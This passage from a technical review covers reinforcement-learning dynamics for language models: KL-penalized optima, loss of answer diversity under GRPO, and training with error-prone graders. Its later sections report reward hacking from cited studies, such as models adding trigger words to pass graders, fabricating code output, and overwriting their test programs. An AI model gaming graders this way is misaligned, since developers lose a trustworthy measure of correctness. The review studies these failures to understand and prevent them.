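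Xiao and colleagues then asked what penalty would make the optimum match the reward model's preferences exactly, whatever the reference policy. Suppose the objective adds R(π(y)) to each answer's reward. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so

r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π)

must be equal for all answers. Under Bradley–Terry, matching requires r(y) to equal log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating gives

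π R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

The solution is R(π) = −log π, plus terms that do not change the best policy. The average of −log π is the entropy, so *preference matching* is maximum-entropy learning with the entropy bonus weighted at 1. In the 60/40 example, the best policy is 60/40 from any starting point.

Preference matching worked poorly on text. *Perplexity* is low when a model gives high probability to each token it produces and very high when its text is close to random. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 2,344 after preference matching and about 7 after standard RLHF. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15 after preference matching and 5.48 after standard RLHF. The likely cause is that an entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over all possible texts, most of which are meaningless. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷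 texts just ten tokens long.

Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy bonus only to responses with high enough probability under the reference model, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. They scored how closely the model's relative probabilities for two responses matched the reward model's preferences, with zero meaning a perfect match. Their method reduced the score from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. These were the largest reductions across different settings of β. At β = 0.1, the Llama score fell only from 1.53 to 1.33.

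The method did not make the outputs more varied overall. In the Llama comparison with the largest improvement, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 and average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens. The score also compares individual texts, not opinions. If each token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make a text about 1,000 times less likely, even if it expresses the same view. The reference model's preferences between pairs of responses were often close to 0% or 100%, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is one reason. The results therefore do not measure how much probability the model gives to each opinion.

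Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety (with strength α) and one that favors answers the reference model considers likely (with strength β). If a share p of raters prefers an answer, its probability at the optimum is proportional to

π_ref^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Setting α = 1 removes the exaggeration of majority preferences. With β = 0.1, a 60/40 split among raters and a 90/10 reference policy then produce a trained policy that splits about 65/35. The approach was tested with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which is derived from the same optimum and trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

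On Mistral 7B, Slocum and colleagues' method gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than raising the sampling temperature of a DPO model. It also scored 10% higher than standard DPO on the hardest grade-school mathematics problems when each model had 128 attempts. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Quality fell as α approached 1, so the most useful settings still favored the majority. The researchers suggest that favoring the majority may help when disagreement comes from rating errors rather than real differences of opinion.

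In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using a length-adjusted entropy bonus and no reference policy. At a learning rate where KL-penalized training remained stable, all three models exploited flaws in the reward model. Lower rates helped the smallest and largest models, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still did no better than before reinforcement learning. When the smallest model's training was stable, it did about as well without the entropy bonus. They ran each setting only once, so the differences between sizes may be noise, but the experiments are evidence against relying on entropy alone.

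Another approach treats alignment as a game between policies, which can produce a mix of answers. According to *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025), this can preserve diversity, but no such method can easily match a chosen preference distribution exactly.

### How close training gets to the optimum

The formula gives the end point of perfect training, but a real run can end far from it. A small β, like a weak entropy bonus, can make B's share depend mostly on how long training lasts. With an even reference policy, β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the one-logit REINFORCE learner would still choose B about 0.03% of the time after 100,000 updates, compared with 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ % at the optimum.

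The error is reversed when a rare answer earns more. On the average path, the same learner would need about 50 million updates just to double the probability of the one-in-a-million answer, because it almost never samples that answer. The optimum therefore underestimates how often a common but inferior behavior occurs and overestimates how often a rare but better-rewarded one does. A language model could learn the rare answer much faster because its weights are shared, so rewarding similar answers may also make the rare one more likely.

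Training can also produce a policy that is more concentrated than the optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, separates two causes of error. The model may be unable to represent the target distribution, and the optimizer may fail to find the best policy the model can represent. In a small example, a model wrote three tokens and earned a reward if the first and last were the same. Nine sequences qualified, but the model could not use the first token when choosing the last. At β = 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on one sequence, although other settings of the same model would have been much closer to the target distribution. A more flexible model that could represent the target still collapsed when β was small.

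Evidence from language models is less direct. Korbak and colleagues cite RLHF experiments in which reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence from the reference policy, and say that their Bayesian account does not yet explain why. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, the largest KL-penalized model diverged only slightly from the reference policy. These findings suggest that the stopping point often matters as much as β, but they do not measure how far the trained policies were from the optimum.

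Developers can test this on pairs of answers without calculating Z. At the optimum, the log odds between two answers should differ from their reference value by the reward gap divided by β. If β = 0.1 and A earns 0.4 more than B, the shift should be 4. A shift of 1 would mean that training had produced only a quarter of the predicted change, and that B could still lose most of its share if training continued.

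## When several answers earn the same reward

Suppose an answer of either kind, A or B, earns one point if it passes a check and none otherwise, and its text alone determines whether it passes. The reference policy chooses A and B equally often, and 70% of its A answers and 30% of its B answers pass. Passing A answers are then 35% of everything it writes, passing B answers are 15%, and the other 50% fail.

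With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so passing A and B answers stay in the ratio 35 to 15. When β is small, failing answers almost disappear, leaving 70% A and 30% B. Dymetman calls the reference policy with its failing answers removed the *filtered model*. The 70/30 result resembles probability matching only because the reference policy was evenly split between A and B. A reference policy split 90/10 in favor of A would produce about 95/5.

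B can keep a 30% share only if the model learns which B answers pass. If it cannot distinguish them from those that fail, every choice of B might fail, as in the previous section, and B's share at the optimum is far smaller.

Without the penalty, dropping B still does not increase the average reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that every policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum average reward, whether it uses one correct answer or all of them. Yet after training, a model often relies on only a few of the correct answers it started with. The cause must lie in the training process or in what the model can represent.

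### How a small lead grows

Suppose a group of ten rollouts contains six passing A answers, two passing B answers and two failures. GRPO gives each passing answer a score of +0.5 and each failure −2. Because A appeared three times as often as B, the A answers together receive +3 and the B answers +1. If A and B are single answers with their own logits, A's logit therefore rises three times as much as B's.

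A lead like this can begin by chance. If two correct answers are equally likely and a group contains eight correct rollouts, the rollouts split four and four only 27% of the time. Otherwise, the more common answer gets a larger update, which makes it more likely to appear in the next group.

The average effect follows from the policy gradient. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of two correct answers, and w the total probability of wrong ones. The average reward is 1 − w, so a correct answer beats the average by w. With learning rate η, the average changes in the two logits are ηwp_A and ηwp_B. The log of the ratio p_A/p_B is the difference between the logits, so it changes by

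ηw(p_A − p_B)

Whichever rewarded answer is more likely pulls further ahead as long as the policy still gives wrong answers. An exactly even split does not drift on average, but any imbalance starts to grow. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in large groups changes the speed of this process but not its path.

The logits of the two correct answers, z_A and z_B, each rise at a rate proportional to that answer's probability, so e^(−z_B) − e^(−z_A) stays constant. If there is only one wrong answer, the sum of the three logits also stays constant. Together, these two facts determine how probability is split between the correct answers at each level of accuracy. The table starts from the 35/15/50 example, treats each category as a single answer, and leaves out the KL penalty.

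| Wrong answers | A's share of correct answers | B's share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10% | 82% | 18% |
| 1% | 93% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 97.5% | 2.5% |

B earns the same reward as A throughout, but loses most of its share while the model learns to avoid the wrong answer.

The drift slows as accuracy rises, because a group has no effect when all its rollouts are correct. In groups of eight, this happens 43% of the time at 90% accuracy and 92% of the time at 99%. The split between answers to a problem can therefore stop changing partway, although training on other problems may still move it because all problems share the same weights.

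Training does little to restore a correct answer that has become rare. If the answer has probability p, it appears at least once in a group of K rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With groups of eight, an answer with a 12.5% chance per rollout appears in 66% of groups, while one with a 0.1% chance appears in 0.8%. When the answer is absent and other correct answers receive positive scores, its share falls. A KL penalty favors restoring it, but the penalty's average effect on an answer's logit is proportional to that answer's probability, so it too has little effect when the answer is rare.

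An answer that has fallen far below one expected appearance per group is unlikely to recover within an ordinary training run, but recovery is possible. By Lochab and colleagues' own formula, an answer at 0.1% still turns up about once in 125 groups of eight, and it then receives the same positive score as any other correct answer in its group. Their claim that the loss is irreversible is therefore too strong.

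### Two controlled experiments

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, tested this on a policy with 300 possible responses. Two sets of 20 responses represented two correct ways of solving a problem. All 40 earned the same reward and started with equal probability, totaling about 96%. Li and colleagues trained the policy 50 times at each group size of 8, 16 or 32 rollouts. The two sets' probabilities diverged, generally more with smaller groups. In the limit of infinitely large groups, where there is no sampling noise, they stayed equal.

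In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether a set of responses could recover after becoming rare. They kept one set at 20 responses, gave the other 20, 10 or 5, and used KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. In 832 of 900 runs, one set fell below one expected appearance per group within 1,000 updates. The set rose back above that level within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs, or about 22. In the typical run, its share quickly fell close to zero and stayed there.

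The 832 figure combines cases where the threshold was easy to cross with cases where it was hard. With eight rollouts and only five responses in the smaller set, that set started at about 1.5 expected appearances per group, so a modest decline was enough to cross it. With 32 rollouts and equal sets, each set started at about 15. The recovery figure is more informative about what happens to rare answers, although 200 updates are too few to show that the loss is permanent.

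Lochab and colleagues used 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and trained with GRPO for 300 steps without a KL penalty. They tried three starting ratios among the correct outputs and ran each five times.

| Starting ratio | Which output came to dominate | Final entropy among correct outputs, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | the initial leader in all five runs | 16% |
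| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | the initial leader in all five runs | 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | the first in three runs, the second in one, the third in one | not stated |

When entropy is 16% of the maximum, about 96% of the correct answers are the same one, and when it is 32%, about 90% are. Total accuracy stayed high in every case, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

### Whether the drift has a direction

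*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) derives that, under GRPO, the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers has no average tendency to change. Random sampling moves the ratio up or down until one answer or a small group takes over by chance. Biologists call this *neutral drift* when it happens to gene variants in a population. Lochab and colleagues instead derive a steady push toward whichever answer is ahead.

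The two papers assume different updates. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use an equation in which the log probability of each answer changes by its reward minus the average reward. The log probabilities of two correct answers therefore change by the same amount, which preserves the ratio between the answers, so the 35/15/50 example ends at 70/30. This update corresponds to the natural policy gradient. The ordinary softmax gradient multiplies each change by the answer's probability before applying it to the logit, which favors the more probable correct answer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) gives formulas for the change in entropy under the two methods, and these formulas differ by the same factor.

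Both derivations are therefore correct for the updates they describe. Under neutral drift, an answer's chance of taking over is roughly its starting share of the correct answers. The initial leader in Lochab and colleagues' experiment should have won 57% of the time from a starting ratio of 4:2:1 and 41% from 1.5:1.2:1. It won all ten runs, which would happen about once in 1,500 tries under neutral drift, so the drift was clearly systematic, as the ordinary softmax gradient predicts.

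Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar ran simulations with eight correct and four wrong answers. They counted a run as settled when one answer had at least 75% of the probability and one type of solution had at least 90%. With batches of 16, the median run settled after about 4,700 steps. With batches of 64, no run had settled by step 5,000. Neutral drift would produce this pattern, because larger batches reduce sampling noise. But the pattern does not rule out a systematic push toward a single answer, since that also needs noise to break an even split.

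Neither equation fits language-model training exactly, because answers share weights and common optimizers rescale the update to each weight. The dispute still matters because a systematic push would usually favor the answer that was already most common in the reference policy, while neutral drift would often make different answers dominant in different runs. Developers could check which is happening by training several copies from the same starting model and comparing which answers remain.

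Even without drift, a model may be unable to represent the filtered model. The policy in Dymetman's three-token example in the previous section collapsed for this reason. Another Dymetman example has five answers, three of them correct, and compares two policies. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers close to their reference proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The second policy scores higher on the KL-penalized objective whenever β is below about 0.064. If a model cannot have both high accuracy and the right proportions, a small β favors accuracy.

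### Evidence from language models

Researchers usually look for this effect by comparing a model's accuracy on a single attempt (*pass@1*) with the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts (*pass@k*). According to Yu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yue and others found that RLVR mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, and can reduce the number of problems it solves in many attempts.

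Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. GRPO raised average single-attempt accuracy from 20.9% to 24.8% for the smaller model and from 36.7% to 37.9% for the larger one. Success within eight attempts hardly changed, rising from 44.2% to 45.4% and from 59.9% to 60.2%. But the answers became more alike, with the proportion of distinct equations across eight answers to a problem falling from 0.51 to 0.44 for the smaller model and from 0.48 to 0.40 for the larger one.

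Some of that decline could have come from dropping varied wrong answers, so Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On grade-school problems, the smaller model's figure fell from 0.59 to 0.38. This measurement is more relevant to the question, but each model was correct on a somewhat different set of problems, and different equations do not always mean a different method.

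Pass@k is less direct evidence, because a model that always uses the same correct solution to a problem still solves it on every attempt, even if it has lost the alternatives. Pass@k falls when a model settles on a wrong answer to a problem it used to solve occasionally. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and it loses nearly all of that chance if training removes the occasional successes. Losing alternative methods can contribute to this drop on new problems, where the remaining method may fail.

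Entropy is harder still to interpret. Suppose a policy answers correctly half the time, splitting those responses 70/30 between two correct answers, and spreads the other half evenly over 100 wrong answers. Its entropy is 3.30. If training removes every wrong answer and keeps the 70/30 split, entropy falls to 0.61 even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

Yu and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in practice when they trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, once with each of six RLVR methods. One method, GTPO, drove the 3-billion-parameter model's token-level entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, but the final model still solved 61% of the problems on the MATH500 benchmark. Across training methods, higher entropy did not reliably go with higher accuracy. In all 12 trained models, entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones,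 so a high average can reflect uncertainty about wrong answers. The researchers also grouped correct answers by solution method and found that the range of these methods shrank in every trained model they could assess. They treat the link between that range and success over many attempts as exploratory.

### Whether training can add new solutions

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) argue in *SAGE* that standard RLVR methods are "fundamentally incapable" of expanding the set of correct answers that a policy gives with more than negligible probability. They draw this conclusion after restating a 2025 theorem by Wu and others, which says that any correct answer with more than negligible probability after training must already have had more than negligible probability in the reference policy.

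The formula for the optimum does not support so strong a claim. When β is small, it multiplies the probability of each correct answer by up to 1 divided by the reference policy's accuracy. If the reference policy is right 1% of the time, a correct answer could rise from 0.05% to 5%. The theorem depends on the assumption that training never samples answers that start out this rare.

That assumption is often realistic. In Li and colleagues' longer run, the model saw each problem five times, with eight rollouts each time. An answer whose probability stayed at 0.05% would have had about a 2% chance of appearing at least once in those 40 rollouts. Training on related problems could make the answer more likely, since the weights are shared. The evidence suggests that RLVR mostly strengthens solutions the model already finds, but it doesn't show that RLVR can never make a new one usable.

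Lee and colleagues think the limit comes from the fixed reference policy in the KL penalty. Their method, SAGE, multiplies the reference probabilities by a guide function that can favor surprising tokens or points where the model has several plausible ways to continue. Adding SAGE to three training algorithms improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy at both 1 and 256 attempts. This is evidence that a different penalty can broaden what a model solves in practice, though the reference model might already have been able to produce those solutions. SAGE still gives zero probability to any answer the reference policy could never produce.

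### Remedies and what they cost

Each of the following remedies treats any rewarded answer as worth keeping, even an off-target one.

The reward adjustment in MARA, the mode-anchored method from the previous section, can be small. To make two equally rewarded answers equally likely at the optimum, the rarer one needs an extra reward of β times the logarithm of the ratio of the common answer's reference probability to the rarer one's. For the 35/15 example at β = 0.04, that is 0.034 points. The adjustment takes little extra compute because it needs only the reference probabilities, which a trainer with a KL penalty already calculates. However, it cannot reinforce an answer that never appears in a rollout.

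Lochab and colleagues' method, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (UCPO), aims to spread the policy's probability evenly among all correct answers. Its objective combines the log probability of being correct with a penalty of strength τ for an uneven spread. In practice, UCPO keeps the total positive score that GRPO gives to a group's correct rollouts but divides it differently. A fraction 1 − τ is divided equally among the correct rollouts, as in GRPO, and the remaining τ is divided among them in inverse proportion to their probabilities.

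In the earlier group of ten, GRPO gave a total of +3 to the A answers and +1 to the B answers. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, UCPO with τ = 0.2 gives them +2.8 and +1.2. A's lead still grows, but by a fifth less than under GRPO. A group with no wrong answers still has no effect, because there is no positive score to divide. The proof that an even split is the unique optimum applies to UCPO's objective, but these reweighted scores follow that objective only in part. In the 20-output experiment, UCPO still kept the three correct outputs almost equally likely, and larger values of τ preserved more variety.

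On language models, Lochab and colleagues compared UCPO with GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, 1 attempt | UCPO, 1 attempt | GRPO, 64 attempts | UCPO, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO's gains at 64 attempts were consistent, and it added almost no training time, but it lowered the smallest model's single-attempt accuracy by about two points. The largest improvement that Lochab and colleagues highlight, ten points on the AIME 2024 competition, is three problems out of 30. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, an existing method that uses entropy to adjust the scores reached 83.1% at 64 attempts, practically the same as UCPO.

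A plain entropy bonus did less well. On the smallest model, the best setting Lochab and colleagues tried improved the 64-attempt average by only 0.2 points over GRPO. When every rollout in a group is correct, only the bonus affects the update, and it can push the model toward mistakes.

UCPO and MARA both depend on an answer turning up in training. Li and colleagues' method, *Targeted Adaptive Replay* (TAR), avoids this by saving correct answers before training. It samples 128 answers to each problem from the reference model and stores up to three correct ones that differ most in meaning. During training, TAR teaches the policy to reproduce a stored answer only if the answer's average log probability per token has fallen below its value under the reference model. It concentrates on the tokens that lost the most probability.

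TAR matched GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on the smaller model (24.9% against 24.8%) and beat it on the larger one (41.2% against 37.9%). Over eight attempts, it solved 46.9% of problems with the smaller model and 61.1% with the larger, 1.5 and 0.9 points more than GRPO. It recovered about 60% of the equation variety that the smaller model had lost under GRPO, and about 40% for the larger model. Li and colleagues also found that between 0% and 4% of the reference model's correct solutions became at least ten times less likely under TAR, even for problems outside the training set.

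Constantly replaying the stored answers was worse. It lowered single-attempt accuracy to 21.7% on the smaller model and 37.6% on the larger one, apparently because the models spent too much of their training imitating old answers. TAR therefore depends on detecting which answers are disappearing.

TAR's main drawback is the initial sampling, which generates 960,000 answers (128 for each of 7,500 problems) before training begins. The GRPO runs generated about 300,000 rollouts for the smaller model and 180,000 for the larger one. Developers can reuse the stored answers in later runs from the same reference model, but they need a new set for each new model. The sampling also produced no correct answer for 20% of the problems with the smaller model and 13% with the larger one, so TAR had nothing to replay on those problems.

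## When the grader sometimes rewards the wrong behavior

Unlike the grader assumed in the previous section, real graders make mistakes. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a short set of tests may pass code that fails on other inputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, which amounts to partial reinforcement of wrong answers.

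Two rates describe such a grader. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the probability that a right answer earns a point, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the probability that a wrong answer does. Their difference is known as Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that passes answers at random has a J of 0, and so does one that passes everything. J is negative if wrong answers pass more often than right ones. The rule-based checker above had a J of about 0.90, and the language model had a J of about 0.50. If option A in the running example stands for right answers and B for wrong ones, J is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

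### A threshold at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how GRPO responds to a fallible grader. Let w be the share of wrong answers to a prompt. Right answers earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR, so the gap between them is J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, which makes the gap J/σ. Putting this in place of the reward gap in the earlier REINFORCE equation gives the average change in w per update:

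dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J determines whether w rises or falls. If J is positive, w falls toward zero. If J is zero, w does not change on average and only drifts with sampling noise. If J is negative, w rises toward one, and nearly all answers become wrong.

In the 70/30 example, nearly all answers are right late in training, so σ is close to √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.46. The equation then becomes dw/dt ≈ −0.87ηw², and

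w ≈ 1.15 / (ηt)

With η = 0.1 and an even start, the wrong share falls to 30% after about 45 updates, 1.3% after 1,000 and 0.12% after 10,000. The equation does not make it level off at 30%, even though the grader rewards wrong answers 30% of the time throughout.

Rad and colleagues also allow for several kinds of right and wrong answers. When J is positive, the most common kind of right answer increases relative to the other right answers, as in the previous section, while the remaining wrong answers become more evenly spread. When J is negative, the pattern reverses, and the policy concentrates on the most common kind of wrong answer.

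### Flipped rewards in a coding task

To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty. They graded each program with a set of tests, then flipped some of the grades at random. After 1,410 updates, they measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of those problems. Each figure below is an average over five runs.

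| J | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The change in direction around J = 0 is clear. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because failing models may write longer answers, which the software cuts off and marks as wrong, lowering J further.

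The theory also predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, so random errors affect only the speed of learning. These runs were too short to test this prediction. At J = 0.3, the model had gained 1.8 or 3.2 points by the end, compared with 8.0 under the perfect grader.

Two graders had a J of 0.3, but the one that passed wrong answers did more harm than the one that rejected right ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to how quickly the last wrong answers disappear, but their formulas for that stage favor the grader that did worse. The variation in rewards, σ, explains the difference better, because for the same J, learning is faster when rewards vary less. At the start, the grader that never passed a wrong answer rewarded only about 4% of answers. The other rewarded about 74%, so its rewards varied more. By the same reasoning, the grader that passes wrong answers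 should have the advantage once more than half of the answers are right.

Evidence for that switch is mixed. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic problems, where accuracy rose much higher. OLMo3-7B reached 87.4% when the grader passed half of the wrong answers and 80.0% when it failed half of the right ones, as the equation would suggest. Qwen3-1.7B showed the opposite order, reaching 82.2% and 84.1%.

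### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats the error rates as fixed, but they can change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers and only 17% of a stronger model's. If such a grader passed 70% of right answers from both models, J would fall from 0.38 to −0.13. The catch rates were not measured during reinforcement learning, so they show only that a change of this size is possible.

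The equation also treats each prompt separately. In Rad and colleagues' runs, the model saw each problem only twice, so most of what it learned about a problem must have come from training on others. Shared weights can make a model much more tolerant of errors than the equation suggests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed every reward on 40% of the questions, which makes J = −1 on those questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a separate test, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although the average J was 0.4, as in the running example.

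Rad and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, the policy instead settles at a single stable mixture. The wrong share in that mixture is above zero and, if J is positive, below its share in the reference policy. With ordinary rewards, an even reference policy and β = 0.1, the formula for the KL-penalized optimum gives 0.005% wrong answers for a perfect grader and 1.8% for the 70/30 grader. Random grading errors can therefore make the final policy worse as well as slow down learning. The wrong share depends only on the gap J, β and the reference policy, so the 30% reward rate matters only through its effect on J.

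The assumption most likely to fail is that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

### One exploit that always works

Suppose the grader passes 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but one wrong answer in a hundred uses an exploit that always passes. The other wrong answers then pass 29.3% of the time. The exploit gets a reward of 1.0 per use, while right answers average only 0.7, so the best policy is to use the exploit every time. A developer who measured J before training would find 0.4 and expect wrong answers to disappear. Most of them do, but once the model always uses the exploit, J has fallen to 0.7 − 1.0, or −0.3.

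The takeover can be slow to appear. If the exploit accounts for 0.5% of answers once the other wrong answers have gone, it takes about 3,200 updates to reach half of all answers. This figure comes from the same equation, with η = 0.1 and a gap of 0.3 in the exploit's favor. The exploit's share is below 1% for nearly half of that time.

(If right answers always pass as well, the exploit only ties with them. The outcome then depends mainly on which is more common, as with any two equally rewarded answers.)

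Egashira and colleagues produced this kind of failure on purpose, using a grader that scored arithmetic answers accurately except that it also passed any answer containing a chosen word. With a perfect grader, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6% accuracy. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then mostly worked through the problem as usual. Nearly every answer then passed, which left little to learn from, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write code that it could not run and to make up the output.

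They then repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. The result depended mostly on how often the model used the phrase before training and whether answers containing it were more or less accurate than average. Common phrases that appeared in less accurate answers caused collapse, while rarer ones tended to fade. A different Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that loophole had no effect on it.

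Exploits also arise without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi report that when one language model was the grader, 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted as a correct answer. In another experiment, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers.

In the simple equation, an exploit that starts out more common takes over sooner, but *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found exceptions. Across 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes, the study measured when half of the rollouts first exploited one. Some models that used the exploit more before training took longer to reach that point. The timing also varied between runs with identical settings, and sampling more rollouts per prompt made the takeover happen sooner. The starting rate helps predict when an exploit will take over, but a prediction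 also needs to account for how the developers will train the model.

### Shortcuts that pay only some of the time

Few experiments have rewarded an unintended shortcut part of the time and measured what happened to it. The closest test is an extra experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which the grader wrongly passed answers containing the word "python" with a fixed probability. When that probability was 80%, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen model at first headed toward collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps and ended at a lower accuracy than with a perfect grader. When the probability was 50%, the models did not exploit the shortcut, and training went almost as well as with a perfect grader.

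Both results probably depend on whether the shortcut or an honest attempt was rewarded more often. The models initially got about 20% of answers right, so a shortcut rewarded 80% of the time was far better than an honest attempt. As the models improved, honest attempts could be rewarded more than 80% of the time, making the shortcut the worse choice. A shortcut rewarded 50% of the time lost its advantage much sooner, apparently before the models had come to use it widely. If the models had divided their behavior in proportion to reward, a shortcut rewarded half as often as a right answer would still have made up a third of their choices.

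Egashira and colleagues also alternated between the faulty grader and a perfect one, so that the shortcut worked only on some training steps. Using the perfect grader on every tenth step slightly slowed the collapse with "python", and using it on every second step prevented the collapse. In most of the alternating runs, however, nearly every wrong answer came to include the trigger. The models had learned to combine the trigger with correct working, so including it did not reduce their reward when the perfect grader was in use. Partial reward can therefore make a shortcut almost universal if the shortcut does not prevent a right answer, but a shortcut that replaces the right answer has to earn more reward than the right answer does to become common.

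In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors in tests that developers actually use. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with a larger set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on other tasks the model trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower than the one trained with the larger set. Only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set contained real bugs. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the larger set.

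The share of wrong programs that earned a reward started at its long-run level and did not grow over 400 steps. A given wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, so it earns as much as a correct program on that task, and no difference in reward changes its share. The reward looks partial only when averaged over tasks, so the steady share is not a stable response to partial reward, though it resembles one. The wrong programs also varied a lot, so there was no single habit for training to strengthen across tasks.

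There is little evidence on partly rewarded shortcuts. Only the "python" experiment and its companions varied how often a shortcut was rewarded, and they used one arithmetic task and two small models. They mainly measured accuracy, not the share of rollouts at which a shortcut settles for each probability of reward. A study by Khalifa and others did track an exploit's share. Its models could overwrite the program that tested them, but according to Gupta and Joshi, only two of eight models learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone. In the study's hacking runs, the exploit peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts.

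### Training with random rewards

Rewards assigned at random have a J of 0, so on average they should change nothing. Rad and colleagues found close to that result, with a gain of 0.6 points. But in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Before training, the model reasoned by writing code, without running it, in 65% of answers. After training on rewards with little or no connection to correctness, it did so in more than 90%.

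Shao and colleagues attribute this to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. A probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while one of 80% can rise to 96%. They argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Llama and OLMo models, which had different tendencies, often gained nothing from the same rewards.

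Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. But clipping did make the policy more concentrated, and entropy rose when they turned it off. Clipping may therefore help explain why a common behavior becomes more common, even if it does not explain the higher accuracy.

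Chen and colleagues also calculated how random rewards, without clipping, change the split between two options. On average, the first update makes the split more uneven if the more common option has less than about 82% of the probability, and more even if it has more than that. A 70/30 policy would therefore tend to become more uneven, and a 95/5 policy less so, although neither option earns more than the other.

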